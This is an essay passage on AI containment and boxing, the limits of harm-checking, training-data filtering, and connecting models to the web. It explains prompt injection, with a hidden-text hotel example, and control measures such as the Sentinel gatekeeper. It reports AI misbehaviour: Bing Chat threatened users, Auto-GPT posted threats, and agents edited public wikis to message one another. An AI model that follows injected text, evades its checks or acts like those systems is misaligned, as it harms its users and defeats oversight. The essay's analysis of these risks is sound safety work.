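4. **Measures outside the box.** These are last-chance ways to stop an AI that has already escaped.

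Isolation is only the third level, and Turchin didn't expect much from it. He compared boxing to quarantine during an epidemic. He thought that if an AI really needed a box, it had probably already defeated its makers' plans, and he guessed that the box might then have about a 10% chance of stopping it.

Layering defences reduces risk because all of them must fail together. If four independent defences each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. Even thirty poor defences that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together in only about 4% of cases. But these figures hold only if the failures are independent. If there is a 1% chance of a single flaw that defeats all four of the better defences, the overall risk is at least 1%, which is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 calculated above. Turchin acknowledged the related objection that a sufficiently capable agent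 might get through every layer or find a route around them all.

He also proposed rationing use of the AI. If each question to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand questions leave about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. People would save the powerful system for problems that need it and give the rest to narrower programs. He guessed that the measures might contain an AI equal to about ten people working together, and that an AI above the level of a thousand people would defeat most of the measures. He called the figure of ten an intuitive bet.

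The whole system would be expensive and would protect only the project that installed it. Turchin pointed out that effective boxing keeps the contained AI from stopping reckless projects elsewhere, which gives those projects an advantage.

### A proof about perfect checkers

Even a box that works perfectly leaves the question of whether experts could ever establish that the AI inside is safe to let out, however long they study it. Yampolskiy advised that an AI "should never be let out", whatever the circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically, using the halting problem.

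Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. It can be very hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture halts only if a counterexample exists. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

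The usual argument starts by supposing that a procedure could correctly predict whether any program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction for that program would be wrong, so the procedure can't be right about every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, given input D, would harm people. Their proof then goes as follows:

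1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program. That is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

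"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Checking a superintelligence would then include checking all the programs that no algorithm can check, so the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

### What does not follow from it

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* proves less than its title claims. It defines a containable machine as one that some control strategy stops whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise allows to act. That definition requires perfect judgment about harm, but a bunker with no network cable isolates a machine without predicting anything. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether physical isolation works, and only limits what people can be sure of when they decide what to let in or out.

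A checker that approves only what it can prove harmless may refuse some harmless things, but it will never approve a harmful one. The crudest version refuses everything, which brings back the complaint that a sealed system is useless. Better versions would approve more, but the theorem doesn't establish how much any particular design could approve.

The proof also covers arbitrary programs, but developers can choose to build a more restricted one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this point about alignment, the property of acting as people intend. There may be no general test for alignment, but developers could still construct a particular AI that is provably aligned. The paper recommends systems that always halt, because people could then check their properties by computation, though such a system may still turn out to be badly aligned. *AI Alignment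 Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic overall, but it also accepts that the computational limits don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, including some for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need rich information about the world and could not stay within such restrictions. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about what useful work requires, and their theorem doesn't establish it. Yampolskiy's one-bit answers suggest that at least some useful work can be done with much narrower output.

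The authors admit that ordinary software has the same problem. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. The authors doubt that such "practical safety" would carry over to a superintelligence, and say that at best the error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. Developers therefore shouldn't wait for a universal safety certificate, but the proof doesn't establish whether the risk from a particular AI is one in ten or one in a billion.

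### Where Tegmark's rules came from

Tegmark claimed that his list summarised conventional wisdom, and these texts support that claim best for the advice to keep AI off the internet. *The AGI Containment Problem* treats preventing internet access as the most obvious part of isolating an AI, and Turchin wrote that isolation mostly means "it cannot have access to the internet". The oracle paper's Faraday cage implies the same.

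None of these writers thought disconnection would be enough, and Babcock and colleagues had mainly laboratory tests in mind. Turchin advised disconnection, but in the same passage he conceded the main commercial argument against it, writing that "AI without internet access will be useless". He doubted that access could ever be purely "read-only" and suggested giving the AI an old, static copy of the internet instead.

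A blanket rule against teaching an AI to code is harder to find. Turchin again comes closest. He lists coding among the traits that could make an AI dangerous in combination with general knowledge and problem-solving ability, and calls preventing unlimited self-improvement "the main instrument of AI boxing". But he also suggests asking an oracle to write the code for a narrow AI that would search for life-extending drugs, so he can't have objected to all coding. Babcock and colleagues similarly wanted to monitor and control an AI's ability to modify itself. Tegmark broadened a warning about AIs rewriting themselves into a ban on teaching them to code at all. The broader rule is easier to state and would also cover an AI that helps to write its successor, but it rules out much harmless work.

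A public API would violate the older designs, which allow only a small, supervised group to question the AI. But Tegmark's reason for the rule was misuse by outsiders, whereas the designers of boxes worried mostly about what the AI might do to its questioners. The nearest precedent is Turchin's section on theft, which suggests that an AI might recognise its owners and its legitimate uses, in case an employee or a spy stole the code. Companies selling access to the public hardly figure in these plans.

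## Limiting what a system learns about people

Turchin's static copy of the internet would keep an AI from contacting anyone, but it would also give the AI most of what people have written about themselves. Other early advice aimed to withhold such information so that the system would have less to manipulate people with. Chalmers's maxim was to minimise input. Tegmark credited Stuart Russell with a stronger rule against teaching an AI human psychology, which Tegmark called "the most dangerous kind of knowledge you can give it" in his conversation with Fridman.

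### What Russell has argued

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) worries about machines that manipulate people. He uses the same social media example as Tegmark but stresses predictability rather than anger. An algorithm meant to maximise clicks can get some by showing people what they already like, but it gets more by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm learns this from the clicks without being taught any psychology, so keeping Daniel Kahneman's book away from it would make no difference.

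Russell's remedy is nearly the opposite of the one Tegmark describes. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them by observing human behaviour. He writes that a machine that knew nothing about human preferences "would be of no use to us". He counts books, films and broadcasts as evidence the machine can use, and he imagines it keeping a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Even the oracle AI in his book has a read-only connection to all the information humanity possesses.

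Russell does object to a machine that picks up human goals by imitation. In a talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he said that a robot that sees he likes coffee in the morning should learn to make him a cup, not to want coffee itself. It especially should not copy somebody's wish to rule the universe. In an interview with CNN (2023), he applied the point to language models, saying that the people who wrote the training text had purposes, so a system that learns to imitate them would naturally end up with similar ones.

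Tegmark therefore describes Russell's fear correctly, but the advice he attributes to Russell doesn't match what Russell published. Russell may have put the point more strongly in conversation or in another talk, though Tegmark didn't mention one.

The two approaches fail in different ways. Keeping an AI ignorant of people would offer some protection even if its goals were bad. Russell's approach depends on getting the objective right. If the makers got it wrong, a machine with a detailed model of every person would be very good at manipulating people. But ignorance is also dangerous. Russell imagines a household robot that finds the children hungry and the refrigerator empty, and cooks the cat. The robot understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, which it could have learned about from children's books.

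### What the training text contained

When developers began training models on text from the web, they gave up the option of keeping the models from learning about people. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, reports that the model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60% of them came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the live web almost three years after the paper.

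Human-written text teaches a language model about people even when psychology isn't the subject, because the model learns by predicting the next word, whoever is speaking. An online answer to a reader's question, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, compares the model to an actress who has to predict how each individual drunk in one particular bar will behave. The training data includes chat room conversations, and it is easier to predict how a quarrel will continue if one can tell who is angry and who is about to back down.

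Companies have since used far more text and often disclosed less about it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as many as GPT-3, but lists the figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "Unknown". Newer models also train on other material, such as computer-generated mathematics problems, but human writing still makes up most of the data.

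A developer following Tegmark's rule today would have trouble deciding what to delete. Removing psychology textbooks would be easy but achieve little, because novels, advertisements, advice columns and political speeches all show people influencing one another. Russell described the whole written record as people doing things and other people being upset about it. A model could perhaps train on mathematics, chemistry and computer code alone and might be useful for some research, but it would be a poor assistant and would struggle to understand requests in ordinary language.

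### How persuasive the models became

Hackenburg and his co-authors, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest tests of whether these models can change people's minds. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to take and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The study ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and included 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues.

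Persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, so a person who would otherwise have ended at 40 would end at about 49. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

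Knowing more about the person made the model only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one. In some versions the model had the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in others the researchers also used details such as age, gender and party to train it or to select its replies. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the simple instruction. But when GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

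These results suggest that withholding books about cognitive biases would not have made the models much less persuasive, since their main strength was producing many relevant claims quickly. But the researchers didn't compare models that had learned about people with models that hadn't. All 19 had trained on human writing, and they could have learned from it how to judge which facts will sway somebody.

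The designers of AI boxes also worried about what a gatekeeper might do, and people's actions don't always follow their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 14,779 UK adults and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed, compared with conversations on a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

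The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, at 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model mix all the techniques. Knowledge of psychology therefore played a somewhat larger role than in the 2025 results, although every strategy worked and the gaps between them were modest.

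The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that pattern carries over to gatekeepers, the most vulnerable would be those who already half want to let the system out. But the participants' situation was very different from that of a gatekeeper in a laboratory. They were paid to take part, gave up almost nothing by signing, and had no instructions to hold out. The experiments show that current models can noticeably shift strangers' opinions and small decisions in under ten minutes, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could persuade a trained operator to break a rule that the operator believes is protecting lives.

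### Removing dangerous material instead

Developers still follow a narrower form of the advice. They leave knowledge of people in the training data and try to remove technical material that could help someone cause mass harm. They usually test this on biology, which is easier to filter than psychology because the dangerous material uses specialised vocabulary and makes up a small share of the web.

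O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. **A keyword list.** A computer searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in without further review.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers had trained on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

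The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main dataset. This also removed some harmless biology documents.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. They did not test whether the models could help anyone build a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, while random guessing would score 25%. So the researchers discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

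The filtering's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. Developers usually make a model safer after its main training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or by disrupting how it processes them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can reverse this with further training, often in a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Filtering is harder to reverse because the model must learn the missing material for the first time, rather than bring back knowledge it had learned to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still had not recovered the missing knowledge. That is more than ten times as much resistance as the best existing methods offered.

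However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and a well-funded group could try for much longer. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards. A study at this scale can't rule out that a far more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its data.

There is less public evidence about the models people use. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

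### What a search can put back

Filtering removes facts from a model's weights but leaves its ability to read and reason intact. This is deliberate, because damaging those abilities would make the model useless. However, the model can therefore use a missing fact as soon as someone supplies it.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with a thousand new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web can find such passages itself, so live access can restore much of what its developer removed. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did help. It scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, including text supplied to the model. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker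 who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems for misuse, because a person could run the same search without the model. Their point is fair for a fact on a single page, but weaker when the useful knowledge is scattered over fifty technical papers, since a novice may need the model to find, combine and explain them. It also doesn't address concerns about the AI itself. A model whose developers had kept Kahneman's book out of its training could look up a summary in seconds, then try out the ideas on whoever was talking to it.

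A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can make use of the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a model without the dangerous material, store that material in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when working for a trusted user.

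## Connecting models to the live internet

Once a model can search the web, its developer can no longer use the choice of training data to control what it can find out. OpenAI tried giving GPT-3 web search in 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had used a language model. Over the next five years, AI companies went from letting models fetch pages to letting them send email and spend money.

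### WebGPT

GPT-3 could write a fluent answer to almost any question, but it couldn't look anything up, and readers had no easy way to tell which parts were true. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave it a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question and the text of the current page, and replied with one command from a short list. It could search the web with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, search within the page, copy a passage as a reference, or stop and write its answer. It had no command for typing into a web page.

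WebGPT learned to use the browser from about 6,000 examples of people using it to answer questions, mostly ones from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of answers, and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model ranked highest. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

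The references mattered most for judging the answers, because judges couldn't research every claim from scratch but could check whether a quoted passage supported it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that judging answers this way rewards a model for choosing passages that judges find convincing, even when those passages don't fairly reflect the evidence. They also worried that citations would make the answers look more authoritative than they were.

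A short section of the paper covers the risks of live web access. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it made such an edit by chance during training and the answer scored well, reinforcement learning would probably make it repeat the rewarded behaviour more often.

The researchers thought the risk from WebGPT itself was very low, because it could only send search queries and follow existing links, and was much too weak to find a way around those limits. They cited Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society* for the idea that a more capable system might find one. They concluded that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch bad behaviour early.

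The people who first connected an OpenAI model to the web knew the old warning against doing so, and treated the danger as a matter of degree. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both worked on AI safety, had suggested the project. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did edit public wikis, as Willison described, but to exchange messages rather than to fake references.

### Three launches in early 2023

Microsoft brought a chatbot with live search to a mass audience in February 2023. Bing Chat was built into Microsoft's search engine and ran on an early version of GPT-4. It read search results and wrote answers with links to its sources, and Microsoft presented it as a better way to search. It couldn't buy anything or fill in forms. In long conversations, it wrote messages declaring love to a journalist and threatening other users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to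 five questions.

Bing Chat could search the web, so it could read what people were writing about it. When a student who had published its hidden instructions asked for its opinion of him, it found his posts and called him a potential threat to its integrity. Chalmers had advised people to give a confined system as little information as possible about themselves and its design, but Bing Chat could find both kinds within seconds by searching.

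OpenAI followed on 23 March with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company's own browsing plugin could only make GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some safety risks but did not eliminate them. Plugins from other companies were less restricted and let ChatGPT take actions for the user. These companies included the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant booking service OpenTable, and Zapier, which links thousands of other applications.

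OpenAI gave several reasons for connecting its models to the internet. A model's training data goes out of date and can't include a user's own files, references let people check answers, and plugins could help with tasks such as booking flights or ordering food. The company also wanted to study the risks in real use. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and get around safety restrictions, and it cited these findings as a reason to begin with a small group of users from a waitlist. It gave the plugin that ran code no internet access.

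Some safety researchers thought this was a mistake. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* argued that plugins would give future autonomous systems "easy access to the real world". It also noted that about a week later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its own model access to Zapier and so to more than 5,000 applications. The newsletter thought OpenAI's decision had probably put pressure on Anthropic. That fits Vinge's argument about competition, but Anthropic may well have started the work before OpenAI's announcement, since a week is very little time to build and test such a connection.

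The third launch came from a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, rather than an AI company. On 30 March he published Auto-GPT, a free program that sent requests to OpenAI's models through the public API. The user typed in a goal, and the model proposed a plan and a first command. The program carried out the command and sent back the result, and the model then chose the next command. Auto-GPT could search the web, read pages, save files and run code. By default the user had to approve every command, but a "continuous mode" removed this requirement. Within days someone had given it the goal of destroying humanity, and it ran some web searches and posted threats on Twitter.

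Auto-GPT was unreliable and often got stuck in loops, so it was hardly dangerous. But it showed that Tegmark's rules about the internet and the API depend on each other. OpenAI could limit its own browser to GET requests, but anyone who paid for the API could write a program that gave the same models much wider access to the internet.

### Computer use and the argument from timing

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced computer use, a feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. The model didn't need a separate plugin for each service, and in principle it could do anything a person at the keyboard could do.

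In practice, the model was bad at using computers. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that it completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with about 72% for people. The next best AI model scored 7.7%, according to The Stack. Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. It also built classifiers, programs that detect when someone is using the feature and whether the use is harmful, because it expected spammers and fraudsters to try it.

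Anthropic justified launching computer use partly by its timing. The company grades its models by AI Safety Level, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at level 2, meaning that Anthropic had found no signs of catastrophic risk. Later models might reach level 3 or 4, and if Anthropic first added computer use to one of those, it would discover the problems when mistakes could do serious harm. Anthropic thought it better to introduce the skill early and start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high".

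The same reasoning underlies Altman's policy of releasing systems while they are weak. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion strengthens it somewhat, since there might be little time to learn later. The reasoning assumes that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Some probably do, such as how to design a confirmation screen or how fraudsters behave. But developers can't learn much from a model that fails six tasks in seven about what a competent one would do if left alone for hours.

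The argument also supports introducing a feature but gives no reason to withdraw it, which becomes harder once customers have built it into their work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4, and continued to offer computer use. This was consistent with what it had said in October, but it meant that the low-stakes period had lasted about seven months. The WebGPT paper's rule is stricter, because each more capable model would have to meet a higher standard of proof before going online.

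Anthropic added ordinary web search to Claude on 20 March 2025, after it had introduced computer use. The feature was available to paying users in the United States and came almost exactly two years after OpenAI announced plugins. The reasons were familiar by then: up-to-date answers with citations that users could check.

### When a web page gives the orders

The Stack quotes Anthropic's 2024 announcement as also warning that Claude might come across "prompt injection attacks", since it could see the screens of computers connected to the internet. Willison had given the problem that name in September 2022. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something the user didn't ask for.

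Text on a web page can redirect a language model because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's contents as one long sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give them different weight, but the model has also learned to follow instructions wherever they appear, so the labels don't always work. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page includes a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI reader to recommend that hotel. A human visitor wouldn't see the sentence or feel bound by it, but the agent might treat it as part of its task.

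Conventional programs face a similar danger when users type commands into a box meant for data, but engineers can prevent this fairly reliably by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable fix for language models. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, more than simple commands to override the model's instructions.

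The damage depends mostly on what else the model can reach. A hostile page could have made WebGPT write a bad answer, but not much more. It could make an agent with access to someone's email forward messages to a stranger. Willison considers it especially dangerous to combine private data, untrusted text and any way of sending information out. This is close to Lampson's confinement problem, except that Lampson's suspect was the program's author. Here the attacker may be anyone who can publish a web page or send an email, even if the author is honest.

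The people who designed AI boxes worried mostly that the AI would manipulate its gatekeepers. In prompt injection, outsiders manipulate the AI. This doesn't require a powerful system or one with bad goals, only one that follows instructions it shouldn't trust. The designers' rule against connecting an AI to the internet would still have prevented most prompt injection.

### The browsing agents of 2025

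The first agents that companies sold for general use on the web had to deal with this problem from the start. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which controlled a browser on OpenAI's own computers. In July, OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT agent, which could read a user's email and calendar if the user connected them, and work on websites where the user had logged in. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reports that the agent's precautions included running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer on OpenAI's servers) and getting the user's confirmation before "consequential actions". OpenAI acknowledged that letting the agent work directly with people's data created new risks.

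In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which put the agent in the same browser where people were signed in to their accounts. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, recommended a "logged out mode" for any task that didn't need those accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best kept for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. A commentary on his statement, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), questioned the company's promise to respond quickly to new attacks, arguing that blocking wordings one at a time achieves little because attackers can generate new ones automatically.

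OpenAI largely conceded the general point that December. It wrote that an agent might meet hostile instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page, and that a successful attack could lead the agent to send money or delete files. OpenAI had trained Atlas against such attacks, but eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes the company's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The company also advised users against broad requests, such as asking an agent to go through their email and do whatever was necessary. That advice is sensible, but it rules out much of what people would want such an assistant for.

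Since then Anthropic has reported large improvements. VentureBeat, citing the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, wrote that 31.5% of attempted attacks succeeded when the model controlled a browser without additional safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Claude Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

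These are good results, and it is now out of date to say flatly that agents can't resist prompt injection, but they don't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, because real attackers study a product after its release and look for whatever the tests left out.

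Attackers also do better when they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, a single attempt in one kind of test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. An agent's safety therefore depends a good deal on where it is working, so a single percentage for a model can be misleading.

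The risk also grows with the number of agents. If ten million agents each read one hostile page, and the attack on it worked 0.5% of the time, about 50,000 of them would follow the attacker's instructions.

### Dots and Muse

Meta launched Muse, an agent that is free for most purposes, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms, send email, book travel, buy things and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada, or around one in forty, set up accounts in a month and a half. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing internal data from some weeks after the launch, counted just over 3 million people who gave it at least one instruction a week.

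OpenAI announced its own version, Dots, on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has a computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. At first OpenAI offered Dots only on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and made them available in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases without being asked each time, depending on which accounts the user connects.

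OpenClaw, an always-on agent that ran on people's own computers, was a forerunner of both Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge, notes that OpenClaw had privacy and security problems. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, while Meta built Muse from scratch, drawing inspiration from OpenClaw.

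Several of Meta's precautions resemble the old box designs. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs alongside it, and nothing Muse does can reach the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that the Sentinel treats reading differently from making changes. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it pays with a card number that works only once. It asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and the user can review a record of everything it has done.

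The Sentinel is the kind of gatekeeper earlier writers described, except that it is a program. It is also one AI checking another, as Drexler proposed in 1986, and it may have the weakness he pointed out in redundant systems. If the two agents run on similar models, text that fools Muse might also fool the Sentinel.

Muse's final gatekeeper is the customer. Unlike Turchin's supervised operators, who have written procedures, Muse's millions of customers are untrained and work alone, often on a phone, and they signed up to save time. Someone who has approved forty harmless emails in a row probably won't read the next one very carefully. One-time card numbers and hidden passwords are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone's attention.

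ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta postponed the agent's launch after employees found security flaws and ways around the safeguards. In a safety report on Muse Spark, the model that powers the agent, Meta acknowledges that the model is susceptible to prompt injection when it acts as an agent, "like many peer models". This weakness is presumably why Meta put so much of the protection outside the model.

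### What connection bought

The benefits that developers cited don't all require the same kind of access. To provide current facts, a model only has to read the internet, and most questions don't require a live connection. Turchin's static copy of the internet, updated every night, would be enough for almost anything except the day's news, so a developer could offer that with very little loss of accuracy.

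A model can also give references without being able to act. WebGPT is decent evidence that references help. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, which was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people. But when asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it falsely answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought", and it had found a web page to support this. References are useful only if some readers check them.

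The strongest argument for connecting models to the internet is that they can do useful work there, which requires letting them take actions. An agent that can find a flight but not book it saves its user a few minutes at most. Even Turchin had conceded the commercial case for going online. Millions of people have now decided that giving an agent access to their email is worth it, though many may not have thought much about prompt injection. A successful attack can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as everyone who has written to those users.

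Developers learned a lot about hostile web pages from putting weaker models online. They could measure the attacks, train against them and lower their success rates within months, and it's hard to see how they could have done this with offline models. But they learned mainly about people attacking models. The weaker models gave them little warning of what stronger ones might do on their own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did with the public wikis, and that episode is much closer to what the original warning was about.

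Tegmark's warning was about powerful AI, and the best arguments for ignoring it relied on the models being weak. In October 2024, Claude could barely use a computer. Two years later, agents were working for hours without supervision and spending their users' money, so those arguments are now much weaker. Developers therefore need a different argument for connecting the next model to the internet than they used for the first. The warning may still be wrong about today's systems, which are far from the superintelligence that Vinge and Chalmers had in mind.

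OpenAI's recent decisions partly fit the rule that its researchers proposed in 2021. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra less than a day after delaying the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Holding back the newer model while connecting the older one is consistent with a rising burden of proof. But when OpenAI opened Dots to many more customers in December, it told reporters it was doing so because the agents had become more reliable and cheaper to run.

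## Where the network is still cut off

In March 2023 OpenAI announced a browser and a code interpreter for ChatGPT on the same day, and connected only the browser to the internet. The interpreter ran programs the model wrote, in a sandbox with temporary disk space. A user could upload a spreadsheet and ask for a chart, and the model would write a program to draw it, run it and correct any errors. OpenAI wrote that cutting off the network made the sandbox less useful, but thought it was the right initial compromise.

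Treating the two tools differently made sense. OpenAI's browser could only fetch pages, whereas a program with an open connection can send data anywhere, or download another program and run it. Isolation also inconvenienced users fairly little, because drawing a chart from a spreadsheet rarely requires anything from the internet.

### What a coding agent may reach

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, need more network access. Most modern programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public collections, and an agent can't properly test a program without its packages.

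When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, each task ran in two stages. A setup script downloaded the packages with the network on, and the network was turned off before the agent started work. From June, users could give the agent access to either a list of permitted sites or the whole internet. They could also restrict it to requests that only fetch material. OpenAI warned in its documentation that a connection exposed the agent to prompt injection and could leak the user's code or passwords.

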